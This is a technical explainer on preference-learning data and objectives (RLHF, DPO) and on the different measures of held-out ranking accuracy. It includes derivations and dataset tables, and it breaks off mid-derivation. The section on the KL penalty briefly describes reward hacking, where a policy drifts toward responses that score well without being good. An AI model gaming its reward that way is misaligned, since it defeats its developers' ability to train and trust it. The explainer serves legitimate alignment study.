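# Preference data quality and held-out ranking accuracy in language model alignment

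## Preference pairs, training objectives and held-out sets

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses and samples from it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining on very large collections of text produces a model that continues documents well but does not necessarily answer people well. Developers therefore train it further, in large part through preference learning, which uses records of people comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one.

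Developers usually hold some of these comparisons out of training, then check how often the model ranks the chosen response in each above the other. The check is easy to run because it requires no new ratings or text. It is less clear how much the check reveals about the responses the model later writes. That depends on where the comparisons came from and how the training objective uses them.

### From prompt to labelled pair

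A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. In the standard procedure, described in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), developers start from a set of prompts, generate a small pool of candidate responses to each, and collect labels that record which of two candidates a rater preferred. The rater may be one person, several people whose majority decides, or another language model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most public datasets either had a single rater per pair or released only the aggregated verdict, which does not distinguish a 51-to-49 split from unanimity.

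Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built the dataset now known as HH-RLHF at Anthropic and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, mostly one with 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose one of two candidate replies to continue the conversation. For the helpfulness data, they chose the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so their choice becomes the rejected reply when the pair is used to train a harmless assistant. The interface also recorded the strength of each preference. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally.

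In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as Pythia-12B. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four responses make six pairs, or 383,802 over the whole set, but Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because the remaining pairs were ties. Many developers use a smaller "binarized" version. *Helpful or Safe?* describes it as reducing the four scores to one winner and one loser per prompt.

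The pairs in the Stanford Human Preferences set (SHP) are comments that people wrote under questions on Reddit, not responses sampled from a model, according to the set's documentation (Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Early comments collect more votes because more readers see them, so a higher score alone is weak evidence of preference. The compilers therefore inferred a preference when the later of two comments had the higher score.

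Newer sets widen the range of languages and raters. *compar:IA* (2026) documents a public website run by the French government, where visitors enter any prompt and vote between two responses without knowing which models wrote them. About 89% of the data is in French. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports on about 5,400 curated pairs that the model's developers mixed into the preference data for an Arabic–English model, making up under 3% of the 195,000 pairs in that training run.

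| Dataset | Source of the responses | Rater | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's own models | Crowdworkers | about 162,000 comparisons |
| SHP | People writing on Reddit | Reddit voters, collectively | about 385,000 pairs |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs |
| compar:IA | Many different models | Mostly French-speaking public | 250,000 votes by February 2026 |

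### The Bradley-Terry model

A label is a bare verdict, and training needs a quantity to adjust. The usual bridge between the two is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number standing for its quality, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

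$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, and Bai and colleagues convert between the two scales at about 174 Elo points to one point of reward.

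This formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any predicted probability. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward. The model also represents each response with a single number, which is not always enough to account for real raters' choices.

### Training through a reward model

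Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older of the two main methods. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the pretrained model to imitate good example responses. They then use two copies of the resulting model. Further training changes one copy, called the policy. The other copy, called the reference model, is frozen, and the policy should stay close to it.

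Developers then train a reward model on the preference pairs. This is typically a language model whose final layer, instead of predicting the next token, outputs a single number. For each pair it scores both responses, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the label that the rater actually gave, so a lower loss means that the scores make the observed choices more probable. Pairs that the model scores the wrong way round, or scores almost equally, contribute most to each update.

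In the last stage the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is trained toward the maximum of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

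The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference model agree and grows as they diverge. The reward model was trained on a limited set of responses, so its scores become unreliable on text unlike them. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward responses that score well but are not good, a failure known as reward hacking. A larger coefficient beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

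All this takes a lot of memory and computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) notes that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most associated with RLHF, requires developers to hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. The policy must also generate new responses at every step. A later algorithm, GRPO, replaces the value model by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

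### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without sampling from the model during training. The method follows from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra.

Take a single prompt and any reward function $r$. Written as one sum over responses, the objective is

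$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaling, so that the probabilities again add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

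Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the sum turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence cannot be negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for that reward.

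As a recipe for computing $\pi^*$ this is useless, since $Z(x)$ runs over every response that the model could conceivably write. Rafailov and colleagues used the equation the other way round. If each reward has an optimal policy, then any policy can stand in for the reward that it would be optimal for, and one can put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The winner and the loser answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, in which $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ stands for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's:

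$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The two terms inside the sigmoid are implicit rewards, and their difference is the margin. Training lowers this loss by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of preference pairs.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the winner is preferred. Reaching it with beta at 0.1 requires the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to grow to about 22,000 times its value under the reference model; with beta at 0.5, a factor of 7.4 is enough. A shift of about 5% per token over 200 tokens produces the larger factor, since response probabilities are products over many tokens. Because the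 loss measures changes from the reference model rather than the probabilities themselves, there is more than one way to define whether a model ranks the winner first.

The derivation establishes that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the data are sufficient and the policy can represent any distribution. It does not establish what happens when these conditions are not met. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ultra-DPO* that the shared optimum hides a difference in what the two methods learn from. DPO learns from raters' own judgments, but only of responses in the dataset, while RLHF learns from the policy's current responses, as judged by a reward model that may be wrong about them. DPO's restriction to the dataset is visible in its loss, which contains no responses except $y_w$ and $y_l$. The probabilities of all other responses shift as a side effect of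 training.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Pairs are on-policy when both responses came from the model being trained, and off-policy when they came from elsewhere. HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback are off-policy for nearly any model trained today. Even pairs sampled from the model at the start of a run become less representative of it as training changes it. Online DPO addresses this by having the model generate two new responses to a prompt at each step. A judge (often a reward model) labels them, and the DPO loss is computed on that pair. The DPO loss can therefore be used with either kind of pair, although most people who say "DPO" mean the version with a fixed dataset.

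Open training recipes from 2026 differ in whether they use DPO. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a post-training stage that follows the recipe of an earlier open model, Tülu 3, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a rule-based program can verify. *Rufus-Air* (2026) sets out a recipe without DPO. Its developers wanted the training signal to act on the policy's own responses rather than on a fixed dataset, so for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, they ran reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model. They trained on only the prompts from HH-RLHF, not its responses or labels. Preference comparisons still influence such a recipe indirectly, to the extent that the reward model learned from them.

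### Measuring what the policy writes

Researchers usually evaluate a policy's own output by its win rate, which is the share of held-out prompts (prompts not used in training) on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a comparison model's. He and colleagues compared the policy with the SFT model from which training had started, using 1,000 held-out prompts and GPT-5.2 as the judge. They randomised which response the judge saw first, because judges tend to favour responses in a particular position. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge during live conversations, comparing one reply from each of two models at every turn.

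A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the comparison model, since beating a weak SFT model 80% of the time is easier than beating a strong commercial one as often. Win rates also depend on the judge's biases. AlpacaEval 2.0, a common benchmark of 805 prompts, reports a length-controlled win rate alongside the plain one to correct for judges that favour long answers. Chen and colleagues call human judgement the gold standard, but warn that it is costly and that the mix of workers can bias it.

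### What held-out pairs are for

During development, people need results more often than they can measure win rates, and ranking accuracy on held-out pairs takes only minutes to compute. They usually divide the data into a training set, a validation set for making decisions and a test set for the final measurement. SHP is split 90/5/5 this way. Bai and colleagues mostly used 95% of their data for training and 5% for testing.

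Validation pairs help decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Loss on the training pairs keeps falling as a model memorises them, while loss or accuracy on validation pairs shows when further training no longer improves results on new pairs. To choose settings, He and colleagues searched over six values of beta for DPO, from 0.001 to 0.5, and four learning rates, which makes up to 24 runs for one method on one dataset. For their reward model, they kept the learning rate with the highest accuracy on test pairs. Any such selection makes the best score slightly too high, since part of the lead will be luck, so a final figure should come from pairs that were not used in the selection. Small samples make this worse. On 1,000 pairs, the number that He and colleagues used to measure preference accuracy, a result near 60% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so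 a one-point advantage for some value of beta may well be noise.

Researchers also use held-out pairs to compare datasets and training objectives, and the result can depend on where the pairs come from. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three older datasets (Anthropic's helpfulness data, SHP and OpenAI's summarisation data). The added data raised accuracy by 4.3 points on Anthropic's pairs, 5.3 on SHP and 7.2 on OpenAI's summarisation pairs. On WebGPT, a set of comparisons that neither model had trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. Most of the gain on the first three sets seems to have come from familiarity with those sources rather than a better general ability to judge responses.

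Bai and colleagues also used held-out data to evaluate policies. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored its responses with the other. If the first model's score rises but the second's does not, the policy has probably exploited quirks of the first model.

### Why the split runs by prompt

All of these uses depend on the held-out pairs being new to the model. Setting aside a random 5% of pairs does not guarantee this, because different pairs can share a prompt and responses. Suppose a rater ranked three responses to one prompt, A above B above C. If the pairs A–B and B–C are in the training set and A–C is in the validation set, a model that has memorised the first two will get the third right, and the validation score then measures memorisation. The score is also less precise than one from the same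 number of pairs on different prompts, because pairs that share a prompt carry less independent information.

In SHP, many pairs can come from the same Reddit post. A post with 50 comments, the maximum collected per post, has 1,225 possible pairs, and a single popular comment can appear in dozens of them. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore split the data by post, so that each post appears in only one part. They warn that the repeated comments still make it easy to overfit the training set. In one experiment, they used at most five pairs per post.

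One conversation in HH-RLHF typically yields about four comparisons. The crowdworker continued the conversation with the chosen reply, so the prompt of each later comparison contains the replies chosen earlier. A random split can therefore put the answer to a validation pair in a training prompt. The teaching text *Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends auditing for duplicate and malformed pairs, then splitting by a stable identifier for the prompt or conversation.

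Comparing identifiers does not catch a question stored twice under different numbers, or a prompt that two datasets took from the same source. Researchers often build preference datasets from older collections, so these overlaps arise easily. UltraFeedback includes every question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so testing a model on TruthfulQA after training it on all of UltraFeedback means testing it on prompts from its training data. WebGPT has no official split between training and test pairs. Cui and colleagues left the WebGPT results blank for two reward models they wanted to compare with their own, because those models had been trained on it.

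## Four ways to measure whether a model ranks the winner first

Researchers use at least four different scores to judge whether a model ranks the winner first. Even on clean held-out pairs, these scores can order the same two responses differently after the same training run. Researchers tend to call all of them "accuracy", "ranking accuracy" or "reward accuracy", so two published figures may not measure the same quantity.

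An example pair shows how the measures differ. Suppose the winner is 100 tokens long and the loser is 60. The log-likelihood of a response is the logarithm of its probability, which equals the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. It is negative, and closer to zero for more probable responses. The reference model gives the winner a log-likelihood of −120 and the loser −110. After DPO training, the policy gives them −118 and −115.

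| Score | Winner | Loser | Ranking before training | Ranking after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −118 | −115 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Log-likelihood per token | −1.18 | −1.92 | Right | Right |
| Implicit reward, beta 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | Tied | Right |
| Separate reward model | Not determined by these numbers | Not determined by these numbers | Either | Unchanged |

### Raw likelihood

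Chen and colleagues count a pair as correct when the policy gives the winner at least as high a probability as the loser. The worked pair fails this test because the policy is still about 20 times as likely to write the loser as the winner ($e^{3} \approx 20$). Under the reference model the factor was $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Training has closed most of the gap, but the pair still counts as wrong under raw likelihood ranking accuracy.

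The argument for this measure is that people sample from the policy, which produces each response with exactly its raw probability. Chen and colleagues therefore consider it more important in practice than a ranking by implicit reward, although they do not recommend it as a measure of model quality. The sampling argument is open to doubt, because a log-likelihood of −115 is a probability of roughly 1 in $10^{50}$, so the policy will in practice never write either response word for word. Their order matters only if it reflects how the policy treats many similar responses.

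Length is a more immediate problem, because every additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. This tends to give longer responses lower probabilities, while raters tend to prefer them. Chen and colleagues tested 14 openly available models on 1,000 test pairs from SHP, the Reddit dataset. All 14 scored between 23% and 25%, while random guessing would score 50%. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 23.9%, about the same as models many times its size. The scores are so low and so similar that they probably reflect the lengths of the comments more than any model's judgement of them.

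### Likelihood per token

The usual correction divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens $|y|$:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

In the worked pair, length normalisation gives −1.18 for the winner and −1.92 for the loser, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 31% and 15%. This ranks the winner first, but so did the normalised scores before training, at −1.20 against −1.83, so a correct length-normalised ranking is not by itself evidence that training taught the model anything. On the same SHP pairs, normalisation raised the 14 models' scores to between 41% and 45%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

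Sources differ on whether the length-corrected accuracy describes the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to sample from a length-normalised likelihood. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) writes this likelihood as $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ and defines a partition function for it, because the values do not sum to one over all responses. Dividing by the partition function does not change the order of two responses to the same prompt, so it does not affect the accuracy.

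*SimPO* (2024) takes the opposite view, that average log-likelihood directly affects generation. Its training method uses beta times this average as the reward and drops the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that this design makes the ranking rewarded in training match the likelihood ranking at generation time, which DPO often fails to do. This holds if "likelihood" means the per-token average, which some search procedures use to choose among candidate texts but ordinary sampling does not. The average can also mislead in the other direction, since a long answer full of stock phrases has many predictable tokens and therefore a high average.

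### Implicit reward

Implicit-reward accuracy compares how much training has changed each response's log-likelihood relative to the reference model. In the worked pair, the winner gained 2 units of log-likelihood and the loser lost 5. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, and the margin is 0.7. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this margin into a 67% chance that a rater prefers the winner. The DPO loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40, but the model still gives the loser a higher raw log-likelihood than the winner.

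The same margin can be computed from the raw gaps:

$$0.1 \times \big[(-118+115) - (-120+110)\big] = 0.1 \times \big[-3 + 10\big] = 0.7$$

The measure therefore shows whether the gap between winner and loser moved in the winner's favor. For a given policy, beta changes the size of the margin but never its sign. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call this quantity contextual preference accuracy. They note that a correct result does not mean the winner is more probable than the loser, and that both responses may have lost probability.

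The measures can also disagree the other way. If the reference model had given −100 to the winner and −110 to the loser, and the policy gave −102 and −108, the raw ranking would be right and the implicit-reward ranking wrong. Both rankings are guaranteed to be right only when the reference model already had the right order and training widened the gap.

Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood also removes part of the length problem, because a long response has a low log-likelihood under both models. *SimPO* reports a weaker correlation between response length and average log-likelihood for DPO than for a version of SimPO without length normalisation.

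A model can have high implicit-reward accuracy without being able to write good responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* with a puzzle whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. Each prompt described a network of points. The winner was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to its start, and the loser was an ordering of the points that did not form one. After training, a model with about a billion parameters reached 99.3% implicit-reward accuracy on test pairs but generated no correct cycles, even for networks in the training set.

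Razin and colleagues also proved why this is possible. Implicit rewards can separate every correct response from every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 1,100. If the reference model had a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of answering correctly, a 1,100-fold increase would make no visible difference.

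### A separate reward model

Reward model accuracy uses scores from a separate network, the reward model. The log-likelihoods in the worked pair do not determine these scores, so a reward model might rank the pair either way. Its ranking of this pair also stays the same as the policy trains. Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore measures the reward model and does not directly measure the policy.

DPO produces an implicit reward without extra training, so implicit-reward accuracy would be a convenient substitute for the accuracy of an explicit reward model. Razin and colleagues tested how closely the two agree by training both kinds of model from the same language models, on the same pairs, with the same loss. The models differed only in whether the score came from an added output layer or from the log of the probability ratio.

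In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which served as winners, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly, on new prompts as well as old. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing. Training had raised the probability of particular words, which lowered the probability of other words with the same meaning.

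This experiment is extreme because it used only eight responses. But on UltraFeedback, which is far more varied, implicit rewards were still consistently less accurate than explicit ones on test pairs from the same dataset. When Razin and colleagues moved from chat to mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had earlier found a consistent disadvantage for implicit rewards in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

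### What training logs and benchmarks report

DPO software normally logs implicit-reward accuracy, the proportion of examples in which the winner has the higher implicit reward. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source training tool, calls this metric "rewards/accuracies". Thinking Machines, which runs a model-training service, describes the "accuracy" in its DPO logs as that of the implicit reward model.

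Neither of these metrics is likelihood ranking accuracy. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average log-probabilities of winners and of losers, but these averages don't determine the share of pairs ranked correctly. If nine winners each have a log-probability 1 lower than their loser's and a tenth has one 20 higher, the winners' average is higher, but the ranking accuracy is 10%. The trainer already computes the individual values, so adding likelihood ranking accuracy takes little effort.

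Reward model benchmarks often include DPO-trained policies in the same accuracy table, scoring them on implicit reward. The established benchmark RewardBench does this, as does *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li used language models to write four responses in different styles for each of 1,097 tasks, and then a prompt to suit each response. A reward model from the Tülu 3 project ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the project's DPO policy, built on the same 8-billion-parameter base, ranked 55.4% correctly. The policy's figure measures how well its implicit reward ranks responses, not how well its likelihoods rank them or how well it writes.

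### Ties, chance and sampling error

Definitions also differ on ties. Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct, Razin and colleagues and Wills and colleagues give it half credit, and Zhou and Li count it as an error. Raw likelihoods almost never tie, but implicit rewards all tie at the start of DPO, so the same untrained policy scores 100%, 50% or 0% depending on the convention. A logged accuracy that climbs from zero in the first few steps therefore may not reflect any learning.

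Ties also affect the accuracy of some judges. In *RMGAP*, a 7-billion-parameter language model that scored responses one at a time got only 43.8% of pairs right, probably because it gave many responses the same round-number score and every tie counted as a mistake.

Random guessing scores 50% on pairs, if ties get half credit, and 25% on picking the best of four responses. The highest scores in *RMGAP* were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on best-of-four. The best-of-four score is therefore further above chance in relative terms, at about twice the chance level compared with 1.4 times for pairs.

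Putting four responses in exactly the right order is harder still, because there are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ possible orders and chance is 4.2%. A model that swaps only the top two gets five of the six pairs right and still scores zero. Chen and colleagues used this exact-order rule for UltraFeedback, where models ranking responses by raw likelihood scored between 1.2% and 1.8%. These scores are poor, but they are not comparable with the roughly 46% that the same models scored on pairs from HH-RLHF.

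Sampling error determines which of these differences deserve attention. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 points either way. Reducing it to one point takes about 9,600 pairs. On 1,000 HH-RLHF test pairs, the 14 models' length-normalised accuracies ranged from 49.5% to 52.9%, so none is distinguishable from guessing. Their raw accuracies ranged from 45.5% to 46.7%, all just below the margin around chance. For the exact order of four responses, the margin around chance is 1.2 points. The raw UltraFeedback scores are below chance by more than that, but the best length-normalised score, 3.5%, is within the margin.

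Testing two models on the same pairs measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect it. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, compared with 4.4 points if each model were tested on a separate sample of 1,000.

### The best achievable accuracy

Perfect accuracy is usually impossible because raters disagree. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer one response of a pair. A model that always picks the response most raters prefer agrees with a randomly chosen rater with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, and no ranking can do better. The highest achievable accuracy, according to Wills and colleagues, is therefore the mean of $\max(p, 1-p)$ over all pairs. This limit applies to all four measures because each produces a ranking.

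If half of the pairs split raters 90 to 10 and the other half 60 to 40, the ceiling is 75%. An accuracy of 72% would then be close to the best possible, but it would be well below the ceiling on pairs with 95% agreement. The ceiling also depends on how the labels were made. If each label is the majority vote of three raters, the ceiling for the same pairs rises to 81%, because three raters voting are more likely than one to match the wider majority. Two test sets with identical responses can therefore give the same model different scores. Many datasets don't include individual votes, so their ceiling is unknown.

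### From a low loss to a high accuracy

DPO minimises a loss and never optimises accuracy itself. Wills and colleagues give an inequality that connects the two, using standard results about the logistic loss. Let $A$ be the implicit-reward accuracy on new pairs, $A^*$ the ceiling just described, $L$ the expected DPO loss on new pairs, and $L^*$ the lowest loss that any function of the prompt and the two responses could reach. Then

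$$A^* - A \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,(L - L^*)}$$

For a given pair, let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the first response and $q$ the share that the model predicts from its margin. The model ranks the minority's choice first only if $p$ and $q$ are on opposite sides of one half, and this lowers its accuracy by at most $2|p-q|$. The excess loss on the pair is the KL divergence between the distributions given by $p$ and $q$, which is at least $2(p-q)^2$. Combining these bounds gives the square-root bound for one pair, which still holds after averaging over pairs.

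The guarantee is weak at realistic values. An excess loss of 0.02, which is small compared with DPO's starting loss of 0.69, allows a shortfall of $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 20 percentage points. If the ceiling is 75%, the theorem guarantees only 55%. The excess loss would have to be 0.00005 to guarantee a shortfall of at most one point.

No better general bound is available at this value, because a policy can come close to the worst case. If raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, the lowest possible loss is 0.673, only 0.02 below that of an untrained policy. A policy that leans very slightly toward the minority response on every pair then has an excess loss of about 0.02 and an accuracy of 40%, which is 20 points under the ceiling. A low loss guarantees much more when raters mostly agree. On pairs with 95% agreement, each wrong ranking adds at least 0.49 to the loss, so an average excess of 0.02 allows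 wrong rankings on at most about 4% of pairs and keeps accuracy within 4 points of the ceiling.

In practice $L^*$ is unknown, so we can't read the excess loss off a validation curve. There is also little need to, since we can get the accuracy directly by counting how many of the margins used to compute the held-out loss are positive. The inequality is more useful for showing that implicit-reward accuracy reaches its ceiling if training drives the expected loss to its minimum. A DPO policy may be unable to reach that minimum, because it must give each response a single score, and single scores can't represent some patterns of preference. The inequality does not apply to ranking by raw likelihood.

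### An apparent contradiction

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, conclude that for neural networks no standard loss, including DPO's, gives a meaningful guarantee about ranking error. This seems to contradict the previous theorem, but both can be correct because they use different baselines for excess loss.

A single pair is enough to show the negative result. Suppose its two responses are near-synonyms whose scores no model in the class under study can separate by more than 0.01, and all raters prefer the same one. The best model in the class has a loss of 0.688. A model that scores every response as zero has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 worse. Mohri and Zhong break ties in favour of the response listed first, which here is the loser, so the zero-scoring model has a ranking error of 100%. As the responses become closer in meaning, the gap in loss approaches zero while the error stays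 at 100%.

Excess loss here is a model's loss minus the loss of the best model in the class. Wills and colleagues instead subtract the loss of the best possible function, which is zero for a unanimous preference. By their definition, the model that scores everything as zero has an excess loss of 0.693. Their inequality then permits an accuracy shortfall of 118 points, more than the possible 100, so it does not conflict with this example. They also treat ties differently, but giving ties half credit would not restore the guarantee, because a model that scores the loser very slightly higher would support the argument equally well.

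How far the negative result applies to language models depends on whether such inseparable pairs exist. Mohri and Zhong argue that they do, because networks are continuous functions and give similar inputs similar scores. But they also prove that consistency holds on a finite set of pairs with unanimous, compatible labels if the model can rank them all correctly and scale up its scores without limit. Such a model can widen the score gap on any pair it can rank, so the two results apply to different classes of model. A policy after a short fine-tuning run under a KL constraint is arguably closer to the class with bounded scores. Its ranking may still be wrong when its validation loss has levelled off near the best its class can reach.

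Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a minimum margin as a remedy. In the simplest case, where one model is best on every pair, if every pair had an implicit-reward margin of at least 0.7 in either direction, the shortfall would be at most the excess loss within the class divided by 0.7. An excess of 0.02 would then allow a shortfall of about 3 points. A continuous model cannot strictly meet this condition if its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt varies continuously, because the margin must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore build the margin into the loss as a target, which is smaller for responses with similar meanings. A 7-billion-parameter model reached the target margin on 58.0% of test pairs after ordinary DPO and 72.3% after training with the adapted loss.

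## Why training rarely corrects a wrong likelihood ranking

If the reference model gives the rejected response in a pair a higher probability than the preferred one, the policy usually still does so after preference training. Chen and colleagues reported this in 2024, contrary to the common belief that such training makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. One reason is that the optimal policy under DPO and RLHF can itself rank the rejected response first. Another is that training usually stops well short of that optimum.

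### Accuracy before and after preference training

Chen and colleagues measured likelihood ranking accuracy on six datasets: HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback, answers from Stack Exchange, a set of synthetic instructions, and validation pairs from Alpaca Farm, which include each rater's vote. Most accuracies were below 60%, for models with or without preference training. The exception was the synthetic set, where the best model ranked 80% of pairs correctly by raw likelihood and 95% by likelihood per token.

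They tested two models, Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, both before and after DPO. These are the raw accuracies:

| Model | HH-RLHF | SHP | Alpaca Farm | Synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2% | 23.5% | 41.5% | 78.9% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5% | 23.4% | 42.1% | 79.6% |
| Tülu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7% | 23.4% | 41.9% | 77.8% |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1% | 23.4% | 42.1% | 77.7% |

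None of the eight changes is larger than 0.7 points. But the developers may not have trained these models on these datasets, so the table could just show that what a model learns from DPO on one dataset does not transfer to another.

To rule that out, Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds for each model, and followed 1,000 training pairs through each run. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, the loss fell steadily and the margins grew. Yet when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly, and some pairs had gone from right to wrong. Accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting.

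Supervised fine-tuning on the winners did not help much either. Chen and colleagues do not find this surprising, since a model trained only on winners learns nothing about how they compare with the losers.

### The optimum inherits the reference model's order

Let $c$ be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the loser:

$$c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

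In the example pair from the previous section, the reference model assigned the winner a log-likelihood of −120 and the loser −110, so $c = 10$.

The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Dividing the winner's probability by the loser's removes the scaling factor. The reference model's odds for the winner over the loser are $e^{-c}$, so the optimum's odds are

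$$\text{odds}^* = e^{-c}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}\right)$$

Let $a$ be the share of raters who prefer the winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model $a = \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, so the reward difference is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, and

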